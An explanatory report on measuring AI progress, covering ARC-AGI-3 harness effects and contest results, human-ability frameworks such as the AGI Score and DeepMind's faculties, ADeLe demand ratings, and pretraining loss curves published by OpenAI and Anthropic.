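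Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the adapter mattered more than the model's reasoning effort setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. If "none" means that the model did no private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve in that run, so most of the benefit must have come from a better record of the game.

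The headline goes too far, though, because the adapter contains no information about the games, and the model still has to discover the rules and choose every move. Chollet makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to harnesses that are designed for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

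Harnesses designed for the benchmark can raise scores sharply. In July 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported 99% on the public games with two Claude models. The harness had the models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. The researchers also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result, and ARC Prize had not verified the 99%. Such methods may not carry over to other games. The harness mentioned earlier, which took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, left it at 0% on another.

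The adapted score is better evidence of whether a model can learn a new game. Human testers remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so taking that memory away from a model makes the comparison with people less fair. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are 20 points apart in the standard harness but only 2.5 with their adapters. Part of the larger gap may reflect how well each model writes notes to itself, which is a narrower ability than learning.

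Comparisons mislead when they mix scores from the two harnesses or from different sets of games. Constantin reports that many articles compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like figure was 62.7%. The Decoder claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Claude Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the easier public games. Opus 5's apparently came from the semi-private games, since it quadrupled the record of 7.8% set there.

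### The contest results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a target nobody had reached in the previous two years. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but its $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. The winning systems are open source and run without an internet connection.

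One of the leading entries took a lot of preparation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the system, which was built on an open Qwen model and scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the contests' public leaderboards. For the games, its agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files they can consult later. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games, so anything it learned about a particular game had to be in those files or its current context. But Frieder also trained some versions by reinforcement learning on records of the agents' work, compressed the model to fit the permitted hardware and made many other adjustments. He credits the result to the combination, not any single component.

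The score of a much smaller system is harder to reconcile with the idea that ARC measures general intelligence. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is about twelve times the 2025 score of o3, which could write software and answer graduate-level science questions.

### Learning or preparation?

Such results support an objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A developer can prepare a model for the private puzzles without seeing them. The model can invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program confirms are correct. ARC puzzles are easy to check, so it can do this with millions of them. It may therefore have practised on something very close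 to a private puzzle before the test.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the benchmark's designers believe this happened with the first two ARC benchmarks, whether developers intended it or not. Their evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's data files represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, although its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. That is convincing evidence that the model's training included ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the data helped or whether anyone generated extra puzzles.

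In Chollet's terms, practice on lookalike puzzles raises a model's priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty, so the model would become less intelligent by his formula as its benchmark score rose. In 2019, Chollet recommended that tests avoid tasks for which people can generate new data at will, but ARC's puzzles did not meet that condition once models could write and solve them.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to explain this way. The designers made the private games different from the public ones and checked new games for overlap with existing ones. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. A model that had practised on thousands of invented games might learn good general habits, such as trying every key once and watching what moves, but it would still have to discover the rules and goal of each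 new game.

GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it learned the games. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact notation for each game, which it used to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. These notes are better evidence of learning than the score alone, because they show the model describing an unfamiliar game and acting on that description.

The change of harness can't explain most of the rise either. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 Sol retained reasoning and compaction in July, and it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra, with the same kinds of features, scored 99.9% on the harder games. The difference must come mainly from the model, but it's unclear whether OpenAI improved the model's general ability to learn or trained it on similar games. ARC Prize tries to exclude specially prepared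 systems from its official rankings, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

The evidence supports the conclusion that the best models can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar game in about as few moves as a person, but it is much weaker evidence about learning in general. ARC Prize itself says that GPT-6 Astra's result doesn't show that the model has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

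Changing the format would help to separate learning from preparation. ARC Prize could keep the private games but present them in a format no developer had seen, such as a network of connected points instead of a grid. It could test existing models and new human players without announcing the change. Suppose people's average score fell from 48% to 40%, while a model's fell from 99% to 30%. Much of the model's earlier success would then have depended on familiarity with the format. If the model's score fell only to 90%, general learning ability would be the better explanation. The test would work properly only once, because developers could train for the new format as soon as they knew about it.

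### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize already releases new versions of ARC-AGI as the old ones saturate. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require models to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize calls the difference between these abilities the "invention gap". In September, it was also considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

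Invention will probably be harder to score than learning a game. In ARC-AGI-3, a program can detect when a player has won and count the moves. An original idea has no winning state, and people may disagree about whether it is new or good. ARC Prize could choose problems where a program can check whether an invention works, such as designing a faster algorithm. That would make scoring reliable, but would also let developers generate similar problems and train on them, as they apparently did with ARC's puzzles.

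## Can models be scored on the abilities that psychologists measure in people?

ARC-AGI tests how well a model learns puzzles and games. Intelligence tests for people measure a wider range of abilities, with separate parts for vocabulary, memory, reasoning and speed. Psychologists usually report a profile of scores on these parts as well as a total. Several groups have proposed testing AI in the same way. Developers could use a profile to see which ability is holding a model back, provided that the abilities psychologists have found in people also describe machines.

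### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

Most major intelligence tests now follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from accumulated knowledge. His student John Horn added further abilities. In 1993 John Carroll published a new analysis of more than 460 sets of test results and arranged abilities in three levels, with dozens of narrow skills at the bottom, a small number of broad abilities above them and general intelligence at the top.

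The broad abilities come from factor analysis, the same method researchers use to look for a general factor among AI models. Suppose thousands of people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. Vocabulary and knowledge scores correlate at 0.7, and so do rotation and folding scores, but verbal and spatial scores correlate at only 0.3. The simplest explanation is that people differ in a verbal ability and a spatial ability, which are somewhat related. Carroll thought the evidence for a general ability behind all the others was overwhelming, while Horn never accepted that such an ability exists.

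*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in a widely used version of the theory. They include smell, touch and control of the body as well as reasoning and memory.

### Ten abilities and one percentage

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency in them. They leave out six of the 16 abilities, mostly physical or sensory ones. They also split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and combine two kinds of speed. Each of the resulting ten abilities adds up to 10 percentage points to an "AGI Score", which has a maximum of 100%.

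| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
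| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

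Neither model could store new memories to any useful degree. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because users have to explain the same background again in every conversation. Developers often compensate by putting a lot of material into the prompt, and they reduce invented facts by letting the model search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long prompts are expensive and fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context.

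*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives examples but provides no fixed dataset, so the score depends on human judgement. Evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, which makes the definition harder to train for than a benchmark, but two evaluators may give the same model different scores. As of August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

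A later score would also miss some of the progress since then. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on FrontierMath's hardest problems could not add any points. This limit follows from the definition, under which a model only has to match an educated adult, but it makes the score a poor measure of progress in abilities where models already exceed that level.

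### Comparing models with a sample of people

The AGI Score has no human results for comparison, so we don't know what a typical well-educated adult would score. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, a higher standard than having a degree. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier proposals for lacking robust comparisons with people. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science and has its own ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

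Evaluators would first give an AI system several tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and be independently checked. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators would calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty.

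Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the people in the sample. That understates the achievement, because few people are above the median on every faculty. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 among people, only about one person in 11 would be, and if the faculties were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would be.

The paper shows only hypothetical profiles, so no real system has one yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly launched a public competition to build the evaluations. Their announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, has the same title as the paper.

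The two proposals treat workarounds differently. DeepMind would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and doesn't prescribe how memory should work. A model that keeps good notes in a file could do well on its memory tests, while Hendrycks and colleagues might call the notes a contortion. For a customer, DeepMind's rule makes more sense if the tests run long enough. If an assistant can still find a client's instructions after three months at a reasonable cost, it hardly matters where it stored them. But some tools can change what a test measures. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history question, which becomes a test of web search when the system can go online.

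### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start by rating how demanding each question is. They wrote a rubric for each of 18 scales, which run from level 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. A separate rating gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.

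One of their examples is a question about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it. It might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A logic puzzle about which As are Bs might require a lot of logical reasoning but little understanding of other minds.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a common rating for each. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the people and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o, on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1.

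A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. The estimate for knowledge of natural science, for example, uses only questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that knowledge. The largest Llama model tested had an ability of 4.3. It answered 62% of these questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would bring the percentage below 40%, while the estimated ability would stay at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't change when new models appear, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

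### One question and one model

Consider an arithmetic problem that appears in *A Definition of AGI*. Janet starts with 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones. She then buys six bags that hold nine blue pens each, and two bags that hold six red pens each. Her total is $22 + 10 + 54 + 12 = 98$ pens. The problem closely resembles those in GSM8K, and in the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou and colleagues give the demands of a typical GSM8K question. They also give the abilities of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B:

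| Scale | Demand of the question | Ability of the model | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Inductive reasoning | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The model has more than enough of each ability, so it should succeed. To turn the smallest surplus into a probability, suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve with a slope of 2:

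$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(4.5 - 2)}} \approx 0.99$$

The slope is only an illustration, and this calculation ignores the question's other demands. If the model's quantitative ability were 3, its chance of answering correctly would be 88%, but at an ability of 1 it would be 12%. With its actual ability, the model would have a 27% chance on a question with a quantitative demand of 5.

The model's actual results follow the same pattern. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where some demands reach level 5. The profile also helps to explain why it scored slightly lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on OlymMATH Easy (61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning but also requires scientific knowledge. A developer who saw only the percentages might try to improve the model's reasoning when it needed to know more science.

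The ratings can also reveal mismatches between what a benchmark's designers say it measures and what its questions require. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, compared the two for 14 benchmarks. Of the abilities that each benchmark either claimed to measure or did measure, the team calculated the share that fell into both groups. The highest share was 40%, and nine benchmarks had a share of zero. The standard is strict, because a benchmark counts as measuring an ability only if its questions cover a wide range of demand levels.

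### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would answer correctly. For each of the 15 models, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on the question ratings and the model's results. They compared it with a similar program that used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with a Llama model trained to predict success from the question's full text.

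The table gives the chance that each predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures in parentheses are the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points.

| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) |
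| Whole tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) |

The ratings' advantage is clearest on new benchmarks, where predictions from word summaries are no better than guessing. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, training a predictor on the ratings takes four seconds on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a specialised chip for the Llama predictor. A company could use such predictions to send each question to the cheapest model likely to answer it correctly, or to a person when every model is likely to fail.

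Predictions on new benchmarks were less accurate for o1 (0.71) than for the weaker GPT-4o (0.83), partly because the collection had too few questions hard enough for o1 to fail. Today's models are much stronger, so the scales need harder questions to measure them well. All the questions were also in text, and success on them is weak evidence that an agent can work with customers for a week.

Even excellent predictions would not prove that a model has 18 separate abilities. Many of the demands rise together, so a predictor can be accurate without identifying which demand causes a failure. In the 2025 version, six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set. But the 2026 version reports that no subset came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power, so it is unclear how many scales are necessary. The ADeLe Team thinks the initial choice of abilities matters less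 than checking the predictions based on them.

Specially written questions would give better evidence about each scale. A researcher could write two versions of a story problem that differ only in quantitative demand, one at level 2 and one at level 5, and two others that differ only in the knowledge they require. If a model's profile showed weak quantitative reasoning but plenty of knowledge, only the increase in quantitative demand should lower its accuracy. If both increases lowered it equally, the profile would not correctly explain the model's failures, even if it predicted results on typical questions well.

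### Do human abilities carry over to machines?

Factor analysis finds how test takers differ, so it can't find an ability that they all share equally, however important. Nearly every adult can recognise a chair from an unfamiliar angle, so a test of this would hardly separate them, yet it took decades of research to make computers good at it. The abilities in the CHC theory therefore describe differences among people and may omit much of what people have in common.

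AI models vary in different ways than people do. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis works well on people because the structure of their abilities is stable over time and because psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. Neither condition holds for AI. One study of language models found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while another found only one. Factor analysis also depends on differences between models, so an ability that every new model has no longer shows up as a factor.

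The same score can also mean different things for a person and a model. A person who repeats nine digits backwards has to hold them in mind, but a language model can still read them in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI and don't include them as abilities, while Hendrycks and colleagues give them a fifth of the AGI Score. A short vocabulary test is a reasonable guide to a person's wider verbal ability, because people learn words by reading and talking, but a model could get full marks after training on a dictionary.

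Supporters such as Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so their abilities are the natural place to start. They also argue that testing narrow abilities separately can expose a weakness that a model's strengths would mask on a larger task. To guard against memorised answers, they recommend rephrasing questions and treating success on any particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

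Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework describes what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. They expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and some machine abilities, such as sensing distance by laser, to be missing from the list. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, another advantage of the CHC theory is that psychologists settled its categories before the argument about AGI began, so nobody can quietly drop an ability after a model fails at it. This protection doesn't extend to how researchers adapt the tests to AI or weight the results.

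These replies justify using human abilities as a checklist. If a system can't remember yesterday's conversation, it lacks something that people have, whatever the cause. But the replies don't justify using a high score on a few memory tasks to predict a system's performance on others. Decades of correlations support that inference in people, but researchers would have to establish it again for AI. DeepMind's protocol would provide some of the evidence, because it includes several tasks for each faculty. If a system outperformed 90% of people on one memory task and 20% on another, its average of 55% would be a poor guide to its performance on a third.

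### Should the abilities add up to a total?

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an average lets outstanding performance in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, and give the example of a model that could score 90% and still be unable to form memories. They chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, but describe other weights as reasonable and recommend publishing the score for each ability with the total.

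Different weights can change the result greatly. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the CHC theory, but it gives half the weight to sensing and movement, while the AGI Score gives no weight to movement. Under the LAPITHS weights, a model that could neither sense nor move would score 50% even with full marks for every other ability.

*A Definition of AGI* gives its broad abilities equal weight, but the narrower skills within them get different weights. Within reasoning, finding general rules is worth 4 points and understanding other people's beliefs is worth 2. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a pointer quickly.

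The alternative is to let the weakest ability determine the total. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its worst component, which seems to favour this rule, although their own score is an average. Applying different rules to their results gives very different pictures:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten abilities | 27% | 57% |
| Average of their square roots, squared | 15% | 49% |
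| Weakest ability | 0% | 0% |

The weakest-ability rule hides all the progress between the two models. It is also sensitive to random error. If a system were truly at the 60th percentile on all ten faculties, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 5 points, the lowest result would average about 52. The square-root rule is a compromise. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 4 points out of 10, its total would rise by 4 percentage points under the ordinary average and by 9 under the square-root rule. But there is no psychological basis for choosing the square root over other functions.

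The weakest-ability rule fits the definition of AGI as matching people in every ability, since a single serious gap disqualifies a system. For that purpose, a list of the abilities that still fall short is more useful than a percentage. For most other decisions, the weights should depend on what the work requires. A model with no long-term memory can add up Janet's pens, but it would make a poor assistant for a lawyer whose cases last two years. Demand ratings make it possible to compare a model's abilities with the requirements of each task. The model needs enough of every ability the task requires, so extra skill in mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory.

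## Can skill at predicting text replace benchmarks?

Any document that a model hasn't seen can test how well it predicts text, because the next word on the page is the answer. Nobody has to write tasks or decide what counts as a good answer, as they do for exams, games and memory tests. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed skill at predicting text as a common measure of AI progress. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that it misses much of what makes current models capable.

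### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure of this skill is the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability of token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. Perplexity is $e^L$.

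Suppose a text begins "After dinner she" and continues "paid the bill". If each word is one token, a model's results might be:

| Actual next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| paid | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| bill | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 1.30, and the perplexity is $e^{1.30} \approx 3.7$. The model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 3.7 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually plot the loss, which they also call log-perplexity. News reports often drop the "log", so a reported "perplexity" of 0.91 is a loss of 0.91.

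### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Compression programs save space by giving likely text short codes and unlikely text longer ones, and the ideal code for a word with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The three words above would take 3.3, 1 and 1.3 bits, or 5.6 in total, whereas a plain text file uses 104 bits for the same 13 characters.

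In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) compressed 1 MB of news articles from 2026 in several ways. The standard tool gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text. Qwen3-14B, an open model released about a year before the articles, needed 0.60.

This comparison overstates the language model's advantage because it leaves out the size of the model, which the recipient needs to decompress the file. Even the smallest Qwen3 model is about 600 MB. Greene estimates that it would beat zstd, a better tool than gzip, only on collections larger than about 2.9 GB. The sender doesn't have to supply a trained model if both sides start with identical untrained models and train them in step on each piece of text as it arrives. The length of the compressed file is then essentially the sum of the losses over all of training, so a model that learns patterns sooner produces a smaller file. That sum is closer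 to Chollet's idea of learning efficiency than the pretraining loss companies report, which describes only the finished base model.

Predicting text well can require ability. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a model has to multiply. But most tokens are much easier, and the loss averages over all of them. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a difficult calculation, and a model's probability for the right token in those places rises from 1% to 90%. Its loss falls by only 0.0045. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large gain in ability, and the loss can't be used to tell which ability improved.

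### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. To support the case for a shared measure, Pachocki published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026).

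GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, was little better, and that steady improvement began only with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the right next token therefore rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 48% for the unreleased model.

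Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and less than nine months at the later one.

Pachocki connects particular losses with new abilities, and Abu-Fadel (2026) quotes the main examples in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*. At GPT-4's loss, models began to benefit from reasoning in words before they answered. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics". Pachocki expects more such abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). If losses kept falling at the recent rate, OpenAI would reach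 that range two and a half to four months after the 0.732 model.

These connections were observed afterwards, at one company that was also changing its other training methods. Pachocki admits that he does not know what the next abilities will be. A loss of 0.69 is therefore a reason to look for new abilities, but people would still need other tests to find them.

Pachocki wants a shared measure partly because benchmarks of specific skills soon stop being useful, while loss has remained "informative". Loss could also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, the blind spot Lun Wang described. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Abu-Fadel notes that the post sets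 neither the first limit nor the milestone.

### Two curves in different units

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's losses in return. 机器之心 reports that the losses fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but that doesn't mean it predicts text better.

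One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each compress a 1,000-byte file into 250 bits. The first model's tokeniser, the program that divides up the text, splits the file into 250 tokens, so the model's loss is 1 bit per token, or 0.69 in the natural logarithms used above. The second model's tokeniser splits it into 400 tokens, so that model's loss is 0.43 in the same units. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

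Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes this difference, but the result still depends on the text. In Greene's experiment, Qwen3-14B scored 0.56 bits per byte on a papal encyclical and 1.87 on *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a largely invented language. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own data.

A new tokeniser can distort even one company's curve. *Don't Worry About the Vase* reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not account for the tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, a loss of 0.904 would equal 0.86 with the old ones, and the early part of the curve would be less flat than it looks.

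In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan as saying that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. The shapes differ too. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). From April to November 2026 it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, even counting the unreleased model. The decline therefore sped up about 2.4 times, compared with seven times at OpenAI. OpenAI's pretraining may have improved more. But the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that recent models look better on OpenAI's test because their training included more code, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* adds that there is little held-out data.

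A fair comparison would require every company to test its base models on the same text and report bits per byte. Several conditions would matter:

- The text should be newer than every model's training data, or secret, and cover many subjects besides code.
- People should have written it, because a company's new model might find text by its older models unusually easy to predict.
- Every model should get the same amount of preceding text, since more context makes prediction easier.
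- There should be plenty of it. If the negative logarithms had a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens were independent, a million tokens would give a standard error of 0.002. Comparing models on the same tokens would cancel some of this error.

An independent evaluator would have to run the test inside each company, because developers rarely give outsiders the full probabilities from their best base models. Both companies have agreed to host independent evaluators, according to 机器之心. Evaluators would also have to replace the text as newer training data came to include it, and run some older models on both the old and new texts to make the results comparable.

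### What happens after pretraining

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also considers it a much better guide to ability than training compute and would keep it as an early warning. The main objection is that companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, which now produces large gains.

The evidence comes from comparing losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported by 机器之心:

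| Model | Pretraining loss, in its company's units | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's in public ones, so comparisons between models from the same company are more reliable than comparisons across the two companies.

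GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places but differ by 15.5 points. If OpenAI built both on the same base model, or nearly the same one, their pretraining losses would match regardless of any later training. Loss may therefore still be a good measure of base models, but it isn't a good measure of the finished systems people use, because very different systems can be built on the same base model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

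GPT-4.5 is a harder case for supporters of loss, because it has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. But GPT-4.5 scores higher than GPT-4o, as its loss predicts, and neither of those models was trained to reason at length. Loss seems to rank models better when their later training is similar. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

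The 15.5-point rise in capability score between GPT-4o and o1 may overstate the improvement in work other than mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four measures of ability sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, a time when OpenAI's loss was barely moving. Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning especially well. The fourth, based on unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data.

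In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. According to 机器之心, METR found that the rise in the Epoch index did not speed up nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss. A 0.05 fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability points, so a forecast based on one period can fail in the next.

Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning wouldn't solve the problem. That training rewards useful answers, and a model can get better at giving them while getting worse at predicting ordinary text.

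### Progress at a fixed loss

In November 2026 Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted the equation

$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date}$$

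ECI is the finished model's score on the public Epoch index, and the loss is that of its base model, adjusted for differences between tokenisers. The value of $c$ shows how much higher later models score than earlier ones with the same loss. It was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%).

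Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The choice of text made little difference to the result, which is some evidence against Ord's concern about code, although a model from a company that had shifted heavily towards code could still be an exception. The work also shows that using the same measure for different models is practical when anyone can download them.

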